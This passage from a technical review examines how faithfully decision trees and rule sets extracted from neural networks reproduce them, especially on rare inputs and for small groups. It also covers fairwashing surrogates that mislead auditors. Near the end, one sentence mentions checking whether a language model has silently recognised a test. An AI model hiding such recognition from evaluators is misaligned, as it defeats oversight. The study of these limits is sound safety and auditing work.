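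The survey lists many features that linear probes can read, including sentiment, dates and political perspective. It also shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, probes were 62–75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99% when identifying whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. A tree that split on colour could therefore be much harder to extract than one that split on ownership, even though either feature can be worked out from the other if we know whose turn it is.

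Other features have no such linear form. Lee and colleagues cite 2025 studies that found circular representations of the days of the week and spiral representations of numbers used in addition. Another 2025 study in the survey found linear representations of relations whose terms often appear together in the training data, such as country and capital, but not of rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. If partial paths behave similarly, the probes would be most likely to miss those that few training inputs follow. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though linear directions approximate some features well.

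A network's capacity to store features doesn't seem to be the obstacle. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features stored and read linearly can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This doesn't contradict the limit on surviving conjunctions, which assumes uniform inputs and depends on the sizes of the weights and activations. But if a network used this capacity on its real inputs, many irrelevant conjunctions could pass and slow the search.

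There is also some theoretical evidence that training leaves useful structure in the weights. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) studies a network trained in two stages to compute the parity of a few features. Its first-layer weights are much larger on those features than on the rest. A second network can use this difference to find the features from far fewer samples than it would need to learn the parity from scratch. Queries would also reveal the features, as with the earlier parities.

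None of this tests whether a network trained on ordinary data contains every partial path of a small tree. The evidence from language models is especially indirect, because Boix-Adserà considers decision trees "almost certainly insufficient" to copy such models. A better test would use networks trained on tabular data, such as medical or financial records, for which an exhaustive or very wide search has already found a faithful small tree. Researchers could then measure how accurately probes with small weights read that tree's partial paths on real records and on random bit strings.

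The test would need to compare the tree's paths with random conjunctions that hold equally often, and the trained network with an untrained one of the same design. A probe for a rare conjunction can look accurate without detecting it, since always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of only 1/32 for a conjunction that holds on one input in 32. The assumption would have real support if the tree's paths were much easier to read than the random conjunctions, and only after training. To show that white-box access helps in practice, the probing algorithm would also have to find smaller or more faithful trees than a query-only search given the same computing time.

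## How closely extracted trees match trained networks

Networks trained on real data may be much easier to copy than the functions in the hardness proofs. Researchers have tested this for three decades by extracting trees and rules from trained networks. On tabular data, a tree or rule set that fits on a page typically agrees with a small network on 85–95% of ordinary inputs. The range is wider on text, and 99% agreement on new inputs is rare for either kind of data.

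### Growing a tree from a network's answers

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. TREPAN always expands the leaf with the most fidelity to gain, which it estimates by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the leaf by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. For example, it expands a leaf that receives 5% of inputs and disagrees with the network on half of them (a score of 0.025) before a leaf that receives 20% and disagrees on a tenth of them (a score of 0.02).

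Each tree was limited to 15 questions, and fidelity was measured on held-out records. Fidelity was 94.1% for heart disease, 92.4% for protein-coding DNA and 95.9% for congressional voting, but 85.7% for promoters. The trees averaged 9 to 12 questions, but some of these were m-of-n tests, which combine several conditions. The 10 questions for protein-coding DNA contained 36 conditions.

TREPAN generates extra inputs by drawing each feature separately, so it can combine values that never occur together. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) kept some of the correlations between features by fitting a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the training data. Their algorithm samples directly from the part of the mixture that satisfies the conditions on a path through the tree. An older method samples from the whole distribution and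 discards inputs that don't meet the conditions, which deep in a tree means discarding nearly all of them. If each question halves the inputs, only one in 1,024 remains after ten questions.

The fidelity measure is F1, which combines the share of the tree's positive labels that match the network's with the share of the network's positive labels that the tree reproduces. On held-out patients, trees extracted from networks scored 0.956 for breast cancer, 0.997 for skin disease and 0.842 for prostate cancer, while CART trees scored 0.949, 0.964 and 0.820. The prostate data cover only 97 patients, so the prostate gap in particular may not mean much.

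Better sampling had a clearer effect on stability. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one random forest, using 20,000 samples each time, 67% of the corresponding nodes matched between pairs of trees. With the older method, only 25% matched, so much of what each tree showed came from the random sample rather than the forest.

The same paper compares trees with rule lists, though the targets were a random forest and a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Trees with 31 nodes were substantially more faithful to both targets than the lists were. But the rule-list program needed numerical features split into bins, which turned the controller's four inputs into 28, so the comparison doesn't show that rule lists are inherently less faithful.

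Frosst and Hinton's 2017 soft trees instead relax the test at each node. Each node takes a weighted sum of all the features and sends the input down both branches with different probabilities, so gradient descent can train the whole tree at once. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each test has 784 weights. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) cites soft trees as an example of fitting a network's knowledge into a more restricted kind of model.

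Soft questions seem to help with deeper networks. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tests surrogates that copy a network only near one chosen input. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers, while soft trees held up better. The paper attributes this to the ordinary trees' single-feature cuts, which approximate a curved boundary poorly. It measured fidelity by R² on inputs near the chosen one, so the result doesn't give a rate of agreement on labels across all inputs.

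### Small networks on tables of records

Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, compared six extraction methods on eight public datasets, with 100 runs each. Their own method grows a tree, giving more weight to mistakes on rarer labels. The table shows its results for networks with two hidden layers, alongside the number of rules in an ordinary decision tree.

| Dataset | Labels | Rules in ordinary tree | Rules from CORTEX | Fidelity of CORTEX |
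|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 2 | 16 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Page layout | 5 | 34 | 18 | 97.9% |
| Waveforms | 3 | 175 | 53 | 88.8% |
| Credit | 2 | 38 | 12 | 87.5% |
| Wine quality | 7 | 144 | 22 | 85.7% |
| Abalone age | 29 | 157 | 42 | 84.1% |

The ordinary tree scored 100% fidelity on every dataset, but Kopanja and colleagues measured fidelity on the same test records they had used to build the surrogates. For credit, that meant fitting 38 leaves to 300 applicants. Even if the tree could choose from only 20 yes-or-no questions, Servedio's bound would allow an error of 62% on new applicants, so the perfect score guarantees nothing about them. The rule counts still show that a tree can often reproduce a network's labels on a few hundred or thousand real records with far fewer leaves than records.

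The reported figures for TREPAN look wrong. The average is about 1,500 rules on every dataset and rises slightly from each dataset to the next, as a running total would if it were never reset. The size of the increases suggests that the trees actually had about two to six rules.

Other studies report only accuracy, which limits what we can infer about fidelity. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracts rules with 94% accuracy from a network with 96.3% accuracy and presents them as highly faithful because the two figures are close. With those accuracies, the rules could agree with the network on anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7% of cases, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

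If a network classifies every test record correctly, a rule set's accuracy on those records equals its fidelity to the network. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, used an evolutionary algorithm to find rule sets that match small networks trained on medical data. For one breast cancer experiment, they trained the network only on records without extreme values, the middle 80% of the data. The network classified every held-out record of this kind correctly, so the rules' 94.7% accuracy on those records was also their fidelity. These rule sets averaged only 1.5 conditions.

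On the remaining records, which had extreme values, the network's accuracy fell to 75.9% while the rules stayed at 92.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of those records. Kodavanti and colleagues interpret such results as a sign that rules generalise better. That may be the right interpretation for a doctor who wants a diagnosis, but someone reading the rules to understand the network would have missed many of its failures.

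The source of the training inputs also affects fidelity. When the same team evolved rules using random inputs drawn from across each feature's range, as would be necessary without the original data, fidelity on the ordinary breast cancer records fell from 94.7% to 92.7%. Both figures are for rule sets evolved without a reward for brevity.

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, also sampled uniformly when building trees to copy models of Boston house prices. In one tree, two of the branches shown contained no real houses, so uniform sampling can use up part of a small tree on inputs that never occur.

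### Classifiers that read text

Text has no ready-made list of features for a tree to test, so in *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took features from inside a language model. They translated the model's internal activations into words from its vocabulary, and defined each yes-or-no variable by whether a particular word was among the strongest matches. They then fitted two kinds of rule to the model's decisions: a logical formula with at most five conditions, which could be written as a tree of depth five or less, and a scorecard that adds up weights for 16 variables.

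The table gives fidelity on held-out texts for classifiers with 0.8 billion parameters. For comparison, the second column shows results for a scorecard based on 16 words that appear in the text. Always giving the classifier's more common answer would score 50–57%.

| Task | 16 literal words | Five internal conditions | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 92.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Formality | 78.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
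| Toxicity | 61.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Film reviews | 69.8% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Sentiment | 62.3% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Sarcasm | 66.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |

The spam classifier is clearly easy to approximate, but the sarcasm classifier isn't, at least with these variables. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on four of the tasks with six models of up to four billion parameters. The 16-variable rules reached 77.3% to 95.3%.

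The rules are also harder to understand than they look, because a reader can follow the scorecard's arithmetic without knowing what its variables detect. When a variable was on, the word that names it appeared in the text only about 10% of the time. For example, the variable "amazing" was on for a message calling a film "soooo bad".

Fidelity was much lower on the 281 texts that the classifier got wrong, where the rules reproduced 66.2% of its decisions. When the researchers kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the correct labels, the rules reproduced 63.7%, so training on the classifier's answers captured only about seven more of its mistakes.

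Recent fidelity figures for images are harder to find. The main result for the bird photographs described earlier is the accuracy of a system that uses a network as backup.

### Finding the best tree on a sample

A low score from TREPAN or CART doesn't reveal whether a better small tree exists. Programs that search for the best tree of a given size could settle this for a particular network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that they need no redesign, because a user can simply replace the true labels with the network's outputs. The program then minimises

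disagreement + λ × size,

where λ sets the price of each extra leaf or rule. If λ is 0.01, another leaf is worth adding only if it fixes more than 1% of the sample.

GOSDT, MurTree and related tree solvers combine dynamic programming with branch and bound. For each candidate question, the solver splits the records in two and finds the best smaller tree for each part. It stores these results because different sequences of questions can lead to the same group of records. It also drops a question as soon as it can prove that nothing below it will beat the best tree found so far. CORELS uses a similar search to find the best order for a fixed collection of candidate rules in a rule list. It can handle hundreds of thousands of records, but only a modest number of features.

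Several studies found that optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate than greedy ones at predicting true labels. A similar gain in fidelity would not raise most of the surrogates above 99% fidelity.

The solvers' proofs may be more valuable than the trees they find. Suppose a network labels 10,000 random inputs, and a solver proves that every 16-leaf tree is wrong on at least 10% of them. By a standard bound, we can then be 99% confident that no 16-leaf tree has a true error below about 8.5%. Hardness results imply that such proofs are infeasible in the worst case, but solvers complete them for small trees on moderately sized datasets. Solvers could therefore carry out the wider search on trained networks suggested earlier.

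### Compiling a forest exactly

Some complex models can be converted exactly into a single decision tree. Vidal and Schiffer (2020) showed how to find the smallest tree that gives the same output as a random forest or boosted tree ensemble on every possible input.

For example, suppose three one-question trees vote on whether a patient is at risk. The first tests whether the patient is over 50, the second whether the patient is over 60, and the third whether blood pressure is above 140. These thresholds divide patients into six cells, and the vote is the same within each. Everyone over 60 has two votes for "at risk" and everyone aged 50 or under has two against, so blood pressure affects the result only for patients between those thresholds. A single tree with four leaves therefore reproduces the vote exactly.

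Vidal and Schiffer's algorithm finds the smallest tree for box-shaped groups of such cells. It builds larger boxes from smaller ones and uses bounds to skip many of them. The number of boxes grows quickly, reaching about 2.5 × 10^17 for ten features with nine thresholds each.

An exact tree can also be far too large to read. For example, a forest of 101 one-question trees, each testing a different bit, computes the majority function, which no small tree can compute exactly.

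Compiling a forest must preserve its output on every input, whereas the solvers only minimise disagreement on a sample. Compilation is possible because a forest's boundaries run parallel to the axes. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) reports an attack that uses the same structure to copy trees and forests with perfect fidelity by querying them. A network that takes real-valued inputs usually has slanted or curved boundaries, so a tree can only approximate it or copy it on a finite set of inputs.

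### Rudin's objection

Rudin's strongest argument for training a readable model instead of a surrogate is that if a tree agrees with a network on every input, people can use the tree and discard the network. If it doesn't, it misdescribes the network on some inputs, and nothing in the tree shows which ones. If a bank explained its network's loan decisions with a tree that matched the network on 90% of applicants, it would give one applicant in ten reasons for the opposite decision.

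A tree and a network can agree on the label for different reasons. If nearly everyone with a valid badge also has a valid code, a tree that checks only the badge will almost always agree with a lock that checks only the code. Gao and colleagues observed something like this when they trained a small text model to supply the 16 variables without running the original classifier. The resulting labels matched the classifier's 93.3% of the time, but all 16 variables were right for only 17.1% of texts.

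Training a readable model directly has worked well on some medical data. Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rule sets on true labels as a baseline, and with about five to 11 conditions these came within 2.2 points of the networks' accuracy on ordinary heart disease and diabetes records. Training on a network's outputs may still help. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN's trees were between one and 11 points more accurate than C4.5 trees trained on the data. But C4.5 is greedy, so an optimal solver might remove some of that advantage. In the more recent medical experiments, once the algorithm rewarded short rule sets, those trained on the network's outputs and those trained on true labels were within one point of each other on ordinary records.

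### Many good models

Supporters of readable models also have a general reason to expect these models to be accurate enough. Many prediction problems have many models that perform almost equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001. The models whose error is within a small tolerance of the best are now known as the Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues argued in 2022 that when this set is large, it is likely to contain a simple model.

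As a rough calculation, if one model in a million is near-optimal, and simple models resemble random draws from the whole class, then ten million simple models will almost certainly include a good one. But it is doubtful that simple models resemble random draws. For a task like majority on 101 bits, small trees are all inaccurate in the same way, so having more of them doesn't help.

The short medical rule sets fit the argument, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that single trees are rarely competitive with forests and boosted ensembles on complex prediction tasks, even when a solver finds the best tree.

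Researchers can now examine these sets directly. In 2022, Xin and colleagues enumerated the near-optimal sparse trees for a dataset, but complete lists soon become too long to manage. A 2025 method by Arslan and colleagues lists the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop early. In 2026, Heile and colleagues introduced PRAXIS, which quickly estimates how good each partial tree could become and drops unpromising splits. It recovers more of the set than earlier approximations and is orders of magnitude faster than complete enumeration.

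These accuracy results don't show that a simple model will agree with a network already in use. A large Rashomon set makes disagreement more likely, because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. They can also rely on different features. Lu and Lee extracted trees from two models of Boston house prices, a random forest and a support vector machine, with fairly similar test errors (10.9 and 13.4). Social status and house size were among the three most important variables in both trees, but the other was air pollution for the forest and crime for the support vector machine. If a lender were already using the support vector machine, a tree trained directly on house prices might not reveal that model's dependence on crime.

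The same enumeration tools could take the network's outputs as labels and list all the small trees that copy the network with almost equal fidelity. If those trees relied on different features, a reader would know not to treat any one of them as the explanation.

### The largest current models

The largest networks in these measurements have about four billion parameters and assign one label to each text. A general-purpose language model writes long answers and takes actions, so it has no single output for a tree to predict. Lu and Lee recommend their method for datasets of around a thousand records, and expect a single tree to be a less efficient way to interpret very large networks.

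A tree can still copy one narrow decision of a large model. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a tree that takes over part of a language model's supervisory work and refers cases back to the model when it has no trusted rule. The tree's inputs are a fixed set of test results already sorted into ranges, so it doesn't interpret raw text. Without such features, someone has to extract them from the model's activations, as in the text experiments, and only the developer can do that for a closed model.

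## How high fidelity can hide failure on rare inputs

Most of the trees and rule sets in these experiments agreed with their networks on 85–95% of ordinary inputs. Because this figure is an average, it only weakly limits how often a surrogate goes wrong on any particular kind of input, and a surrogate can get every rare input wrong and still score well. People who reject average agreement as a safety target point out that the most serious errors often occur on rare inputs.

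### How much error fits in a rare region

Suppose a surrogate disagrees with a network on a fraction ε of all inputs, and a region contains a fraction p of them. Even if every disagreement falls inside the region, the rate of disagreement there can't exceed

min(1, ε/p).

ε alone gives no stronger bound, because the surrogate may match the network everywhere outside the region. For example, a surrogate with 99.9% fidelity can disagree with the network on every input in a region with probability 0.05%, and those inputs account for only half of its disagreements. The table gives the highest possible disagreement rate inside regions of three sizes.

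| Overall fidelity | Region with 10% of inputs | Region with 1% | Region with 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 20% |

Overall fidelity has to reach 99.9995% to guarantee 99% agreement in a region with probability 0.05%. With an edge of 0.3, the boosting bound allows 22 levels for 99% fidelity but 64 levels for 99.9995% fidelity.

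An extreme case is IsEdge, a function Koch and colleagues used in their hardness proof. Its input is a set of vertices in a graph, and it outputs 1 only if the set consists of the two ends of an edge. For a graph with 20 vertices and 30 edges, it outputs 1 on 30 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. A tree with a single leaf that always outputs 0 is therefore 99.997% faithful under the uniform distribution, yet it misses every positive input. If each vertex has three edges, any vertex cover needs at least ten vertices, so an exact tree needs at least 40 questions, compared with none in the one-leaf tree. Random testing would probably not reveal the failure, since 10,000 uniform inputs have a 75% chance of containing no positive one.

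The same tree has much lower fidelity if edges come up more often. Koch and colleagues' proof for constant error puts a quarter of the probability on the edges' inputs, and under those weights the tree's fidelity is only 75%. The relevant figure depends on how often edges occur in use and how serious it is to miss one.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* distinguishes expected error, the average over inputs, from worst-case error, the largest error on any input. With two labels, worst-case error is 1 if the surrogate disagrees with the network on even one input. The paper's complexity gap theorem implies that any much simpler surrogate will disagree somewhere, so worst-case error isn't useful for comparing them. Error within a specified region is more informative than either measure.

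### Why tree-building programs miss exceptions

The bound shows that a high-fidelity tree can fail on rare inputs, and the way programs build trees makes this likely, because they score each leaf by the share of inputs it corrects. The lock described earlier, for example, stays shut whenever the alarm is on and otherwise opens for a valid badge or code. If the alarm is on for one visit in 2,000, a rule list that leaves out the alarm has at least 99.95% fidelity, but it would open the lock during an alarm for anyone with a valid badge or code.

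A solver that adds a penalty of λ for each rule, like those described earlier, would leave out the alarm rule at λ = 0.01, because the rule reduces disagreement by at most 0.0005. Every rule in the best list must decide at least a fraction λ of the inputs. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) set λ to 0.005 or 0.01 in their experiments with rule lists. If the objective has no other terms, those settings exclude any rule that decides fewer than 0.5% or 1% of inputs.

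For a tree, an exception may have to be even more common to be worth including. If separating a region from the rest of its leaf takes five questions, the tree gains five leaves, so at λ = 0.01 the region must contain at least 5% of inputs to justify them.

Capping the tree's size has a similar effect. Under TREPAN's scoring, a leaf that receives 0.05% of inputs and gets them all wrong scores 0.0005. A leaf that receives 20% and gets one in a hundred wrong scores 0.002, so TREPAN expands it first and may reach its limit of 15 questions before it expands the rarely reached leaf.

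None of these programs accounts for how serious an error is. They still get many rare inputs right, because a rule that fits common inputs often fits rare ones too. They go wrong on exceptions, and safety rules are often exceptions, since they apply rarely and override the system's normal behavior.

### Agreement that stops at the edge of the data

If a kind of input never occurs in the data, p is zero, and even perfect measured fidelity puts no limit on disagreement there. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how much this matters in practice. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict which closing bracket comes next in a sequence of balanced brackets. The training data had 200,000 sequences, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep.

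The researchers then simplified one part of the network, the attention step that finds the matching open bracket. One method compressed the vectors used in that step from 32 dimensions to a few, choosing the dimensions that captured the most variation in 1,000 training sequences. With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so anyone who studied the simplified version would have underestimated what the network could do.

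Another simplification, which made the network attend only to the highest-scoring position, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original well on every test except sequences nested more than ten deep, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version did slightly better. Someone relying on the simplified version would therefore have missed some of the original's failures.

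These are simplified networks rather than trees, but the test was lenient in that it changed only one attention step. The gap also appeared in larger models trained to complete Java code. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and 61% in programming languages absent from training. However, Java code with deeper nesting than the training examples showed no clear gap, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket.

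Compression can drop a feature for much the same reason that a tree drops a rare region. It keeps whatever accounts for most of the variation, so it can lose an important feature that accounts for little. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compresses a network that has learned one easy feature and one hard one. With two dimensions left, the network still identifies the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stays at chance until it has at least four dimensions.

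Later work has extended the finding to interpretability tools that rewrite a network's activations as combinations of readable features. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) kept a toy network and its explanation fixed while gradually changing the inputs, and the explanation became less faithful as the change grew. It also checked its results on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, two language models that are small by current standards. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that researchers have barely tested whether such explanations survive adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail.

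Some evidence suggests that a network's behavior on new kinds of input can be predicted from how it processes familiar ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small Transformers on tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly but give different answers on new kinds of input. They predicted which rule each network would follow on the new inputs using only its attention patterns on familiar ones. But attention patterns are internal to the network, and a tree fitted to the outputs on familiar inputs could not have distinguished networks that all gave the same correct answers there.

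### Gaps between groups of people

Rare inputs can also come from a particular group of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity separately for groups defined by sex or race. They used four datasets, on income, law students, intensive care patients and criminal defendants, and fitted the surrogates without group membership as an input.

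When small trees copied neural networks, fidelity for the worst-served group was 11.5 percentage points below the average on the law school data, but only about one point below it on the other three datasets. The law school data have five racial groups and the other datasets have two groups each, so the law school groups are probably smaller, which allows errors to be more concentrated in one group. The worst-served group was not always the smallest. Repeating records from smaller groups until all groups were equally common in the training data did not reliably close the gaps.

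A surrogate can work badly for a group even if it doesn't use group membership. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that language models writing explanations made mistakes on certain feature values regardless of group, but those values were more common in some groups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) isolated gender more directly by comparing sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she", and also found differences in how faithful the explanations were.

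These gaps also distort what a surrogate shows about discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that replacing a network with a surrogate changes the difference in approval rates between two groups by exactly the difference between the groups' average signed errors. Suppose a network approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, and the groups are equally large. A surrogate that approves an extra 10% of the second group, raising its approval rate to 50%, and otherwise agrees with the network has 95% fidelity but halves the gap in approval rates. If the second group is only a tenth of the population, the gap is still halved, but fidelity is 99%.

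### Faithful surrogates that leave out what the network uses

Someone can create such errors deliberately to make a network look fairer, which Aïvodji and colleagues call fairwashing. Their program searches for rule lists that agree with a model but show a smaller difference between groups. On the income data, the original model's rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The best rule list had a gap of 5.8 points and still agreed with the model on 90.8% of people. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the original model and the least important in the rule list. The approach was less convincing on data about reoffending, where the chosen list had a fidelity of only 74.8%.

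Misleading surrogates are harder to detect because they usually don't fail on people outside the sample they were built for. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that their surrogates usually had similar fidelity and apparent fairness on people held back from the search. The surrogates could also transfer between models. One was 95% faithful to the neural network it was built to copy, and 93–95% faithful to three other models trained on the same income data.

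A surrogate can also test a different feature than the one the network uses, like the badge-only tree for a lock that checks codes. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this can happen even at perfect fidelity. In their example, the network uses a feature it should not, but that feature always equals the one the surrogate tests, so the two models differ only on inputs with probability zero.

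They then tested whether such surrogates mislead people. They built a classifier from records of about 32,000 US defendants. It used race and gender to predict who would flee or reoffend on bail. The classifier was a readable set of rules, so they could show it to people and measure how many trusted it. They also built three surrogates with nearly equal fidelity. Each of 41 law students saw either the classifier or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

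| What the student saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Past jail terms and missed court dates | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Surrogate A | 98.9% | Included | Included | 10% |
| Surrogate B | 97.3% | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Surrogate C | 98.2% | Left out | Included | 88% |

The percentages are rough, with only about ten students per version, but trust differed sharply between versions. Fidelity did not explain the difference, since the most faithful surrogate earned almost no trust. Trust depended on whether race and gender appeared in the surrogate. Six other students could ask how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one of them trusted it.

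The students wanted to know whether a defendant's race would change the decision. They can't tell from agreement on recorded defendants, because other features in the records may serve as proxies for race. They could test this directly by changing only the race in a record and running the network again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes more generally that a mechanism missing from a simplified model may still be present in the original.

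Some attacks exploit the artificial inputs that explanation tools generate. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reproduced one in which a model relies only on a protected feature, such as race, for every realistic input. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, still ranked irrelevant features as the most important. TREPAN also generates artificial inputs, so a tree could match a network closely on those inputs but misrepresent how the network handles real ones.

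Auditors can treat large differences in fidelity between groups as a warning sign of fairwashing. However, any imperfect surrogate will have some differences, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes that fairwashing can't be ruled out in general. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, cites a proof that detecting it is NP-hard under certain assumptions.

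### What average fidelity can and cannot support

Defenders of surrogates can argue that a simple model need not be right about everything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a compressed model that people should judge on the questions they care about. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) likewise defines faithfulness on a stated set of uses, but warns that using one surrogate for all inputs may obscure regions where a model behaves differently.

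Average fidelity is often enough for explaining common behaviour. A tree with 95% fidelity can show a developer the main reasons a network rejects so many loan applications. The ε/p bound guarantees that the tree agrees with the network on at least 75% of the applications in any pattern that covers a fifth of them, and it usually agrees on far more. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) takes this approach to automated essay marking. Its best surrogates reproduced 81–95% of the variance in a network's scores, and the paper presents their explanations as an account of only that share of the network's behaviour.

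Average fidelity also supports estimates of totals. If a tree with 99% fidelity approves 30% of applicants, the network approves between 29% and 31%. A tree can also safely replace the network if no single disagreement is very harmful, because the average loss per decision is at most ε times the loss from the worst disagreement. But if the worst disagreement causes 10,000 times the loss of an ordinary one, even 99.9% fidelity allows an average loss per decision ten times that of an ordinary disagreement.

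High average fidelity cannot support a claim that a network never does something. Suppose a tree with 99.9% fidelity never approves a dangerous drug combination. The network could still approve one up to 1,000 times in a million prescriptions. Average fidelity also cannot establish how a network treats a small group, what it will do in conditions absent from the data, or whether it relies on a forbidden feature.

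High fidelity is also a poor guide to security. If a lock wrongly opens for one badge number in a million, an attacker who knows that number will use it every time, so its rarity among ordinary visitors offers no protection.

Finally, measuring fidelity requires the network's answer for comparison. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that people most need interpretability tools when no other method can check the result, such as when they ask whether a language model has recognised a test without saying so. A high score on questions with known answers is some reason to trust a tool on these harder questions, but only to the extent that both kinds depend on the same factors.

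## What can be guaranteed on rare inputs

Average fidelity puts almost no limit on errors in a rare region. Other kinds of evidence can limit these errors, but each has a demanding requirement, such as a huge number of test inputs, a precise description of the region, or a network small enough to analyse exactly.

### Testing by sampling

Suppose a region has probability p, and we want to show that the tree and the network disagree on at most a fraction η of the inputs in it. If they disagreed more often than that, each random input would reveal a disagreement with probability above pη. The chance that N inputs reveal none would then be below (1 − pη)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about

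3/(pη).

For a region with probability 10^(−5) and η = 0.01, the guarantee requires 30 million random inputs with no disagreement in the region. Only about 300 of them fall in the region, and the rest provide no evidence about it. The network supplies the labels, so the main obstacle may be collecting the inputs rather than computing time. A hospital with 100,000 patients a year would need 300 years to collect them.

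One disagreement in the region raises the requirement to about 47 million inputs, and no amount of sampling can show that the rate is exactly zero. The calculation also assumes that we chose the region before testing. To make the same claim about 1,000 equally rare regions at once, with 95% confidence overall, we would need about 99 million inputs.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) notes that practical extraction methods usually have no theoretical guarantee of fidelity, and provides one. But a PAC guarantee concerns average error, so extending it to a rare region still requires a very small ε and a correspondingly large sample.

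If we can draw inputs directly from the region, about 300 are enough, however rare the region is. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses this to find boxes of inputs to which a network responds in the same way. It takes the boxes from the leaves of randomised trees, tests each one on newly drawn points, and discards those that fail. A 1942 result by Wilks determines how many points it needs. The guarantee applies to the distribution of the new points. If they are spread evenly through a box, it limits the share of the box's volume where the network responds differently, but real inputs may cluster in that part of the box.

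### Giving rare inputs more weight

The same idea can help when building the tree. Let D be the ordinary distribution and R the distribution of rare inputs. We build and test the tree on a mixture that draws from R with probability λ and from D otherwise. If the tree's error on the mixture is ε, then λ times its error on R can't exceed ε, so its error on R is at most

ε/λ.

With λ = 1/2, an error of 1% on the mixture guarantees an error of at most 2% on the rare inputs and at most 2% on the ordinary ones. Bressan and colleagues used the same inequality in the opposite direction to show that a mixture of hard distributions is also hard.

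Reweighting also reduces the depth that boosting needs. With an edge of 0.3, a tree built on ordinary inputs needs 86 levels to guarantee 1% error in a region of probability 10^(−5), because its overall error has to be 10^(−7). If half of the inputs come from the region, an overall error of 0.5% is enough, and the tree needs 26 levels.

In the lock example, the alarm was on for one visit in 2,000, and a solver with a penalty of 0.01 per rule left out the alarm rule. If we make half of the training visits alarm visits, the rule is worth including as long as more than 2% of the people who visit while the alarm is on have a valid badge or code.

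These guarantees require someone to specify the rare distribution and sample from it. That is easy for the alarm, which is a single bit, but impossible for a dangerous situation that nobody has thought of. A simulator can supply inputs that are hard to collect, but if its event probabilities differ from the real ones by up to τ, the bound becomes ε/λ + τ. Covering more kinds of rare input also weakens the bound, because each kind gets a smaller weight. With nine rare distributions and the ordinary one weighted equally, 1% error on the mixture guarantees only that the error on each is at most 10%.

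### Getting listed inputs exactly right

Sometimes people can list the inputs on which a mistake would be serious, such as 10,000 dangerous drug combinations. For any classifier in the third case of Bressan and colleagues' theorem, the majority-vote construction in their proof gives a tree that is right on every input in any finite list. The tree's depth is at most a constant κ, which stays the same even if the list grows to a million inputs.

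The same tree can also be accurate on ordinary inputs. The proof controls the tree's error under a given distribution by making the tree exact on a finite sample, and we can add the 10,000 combinations to that sample. The resulting tree still has depth at most κ, gets all 10,000 combinations right, and is wrong on at most a fraction ε of ordinary prescriptions.

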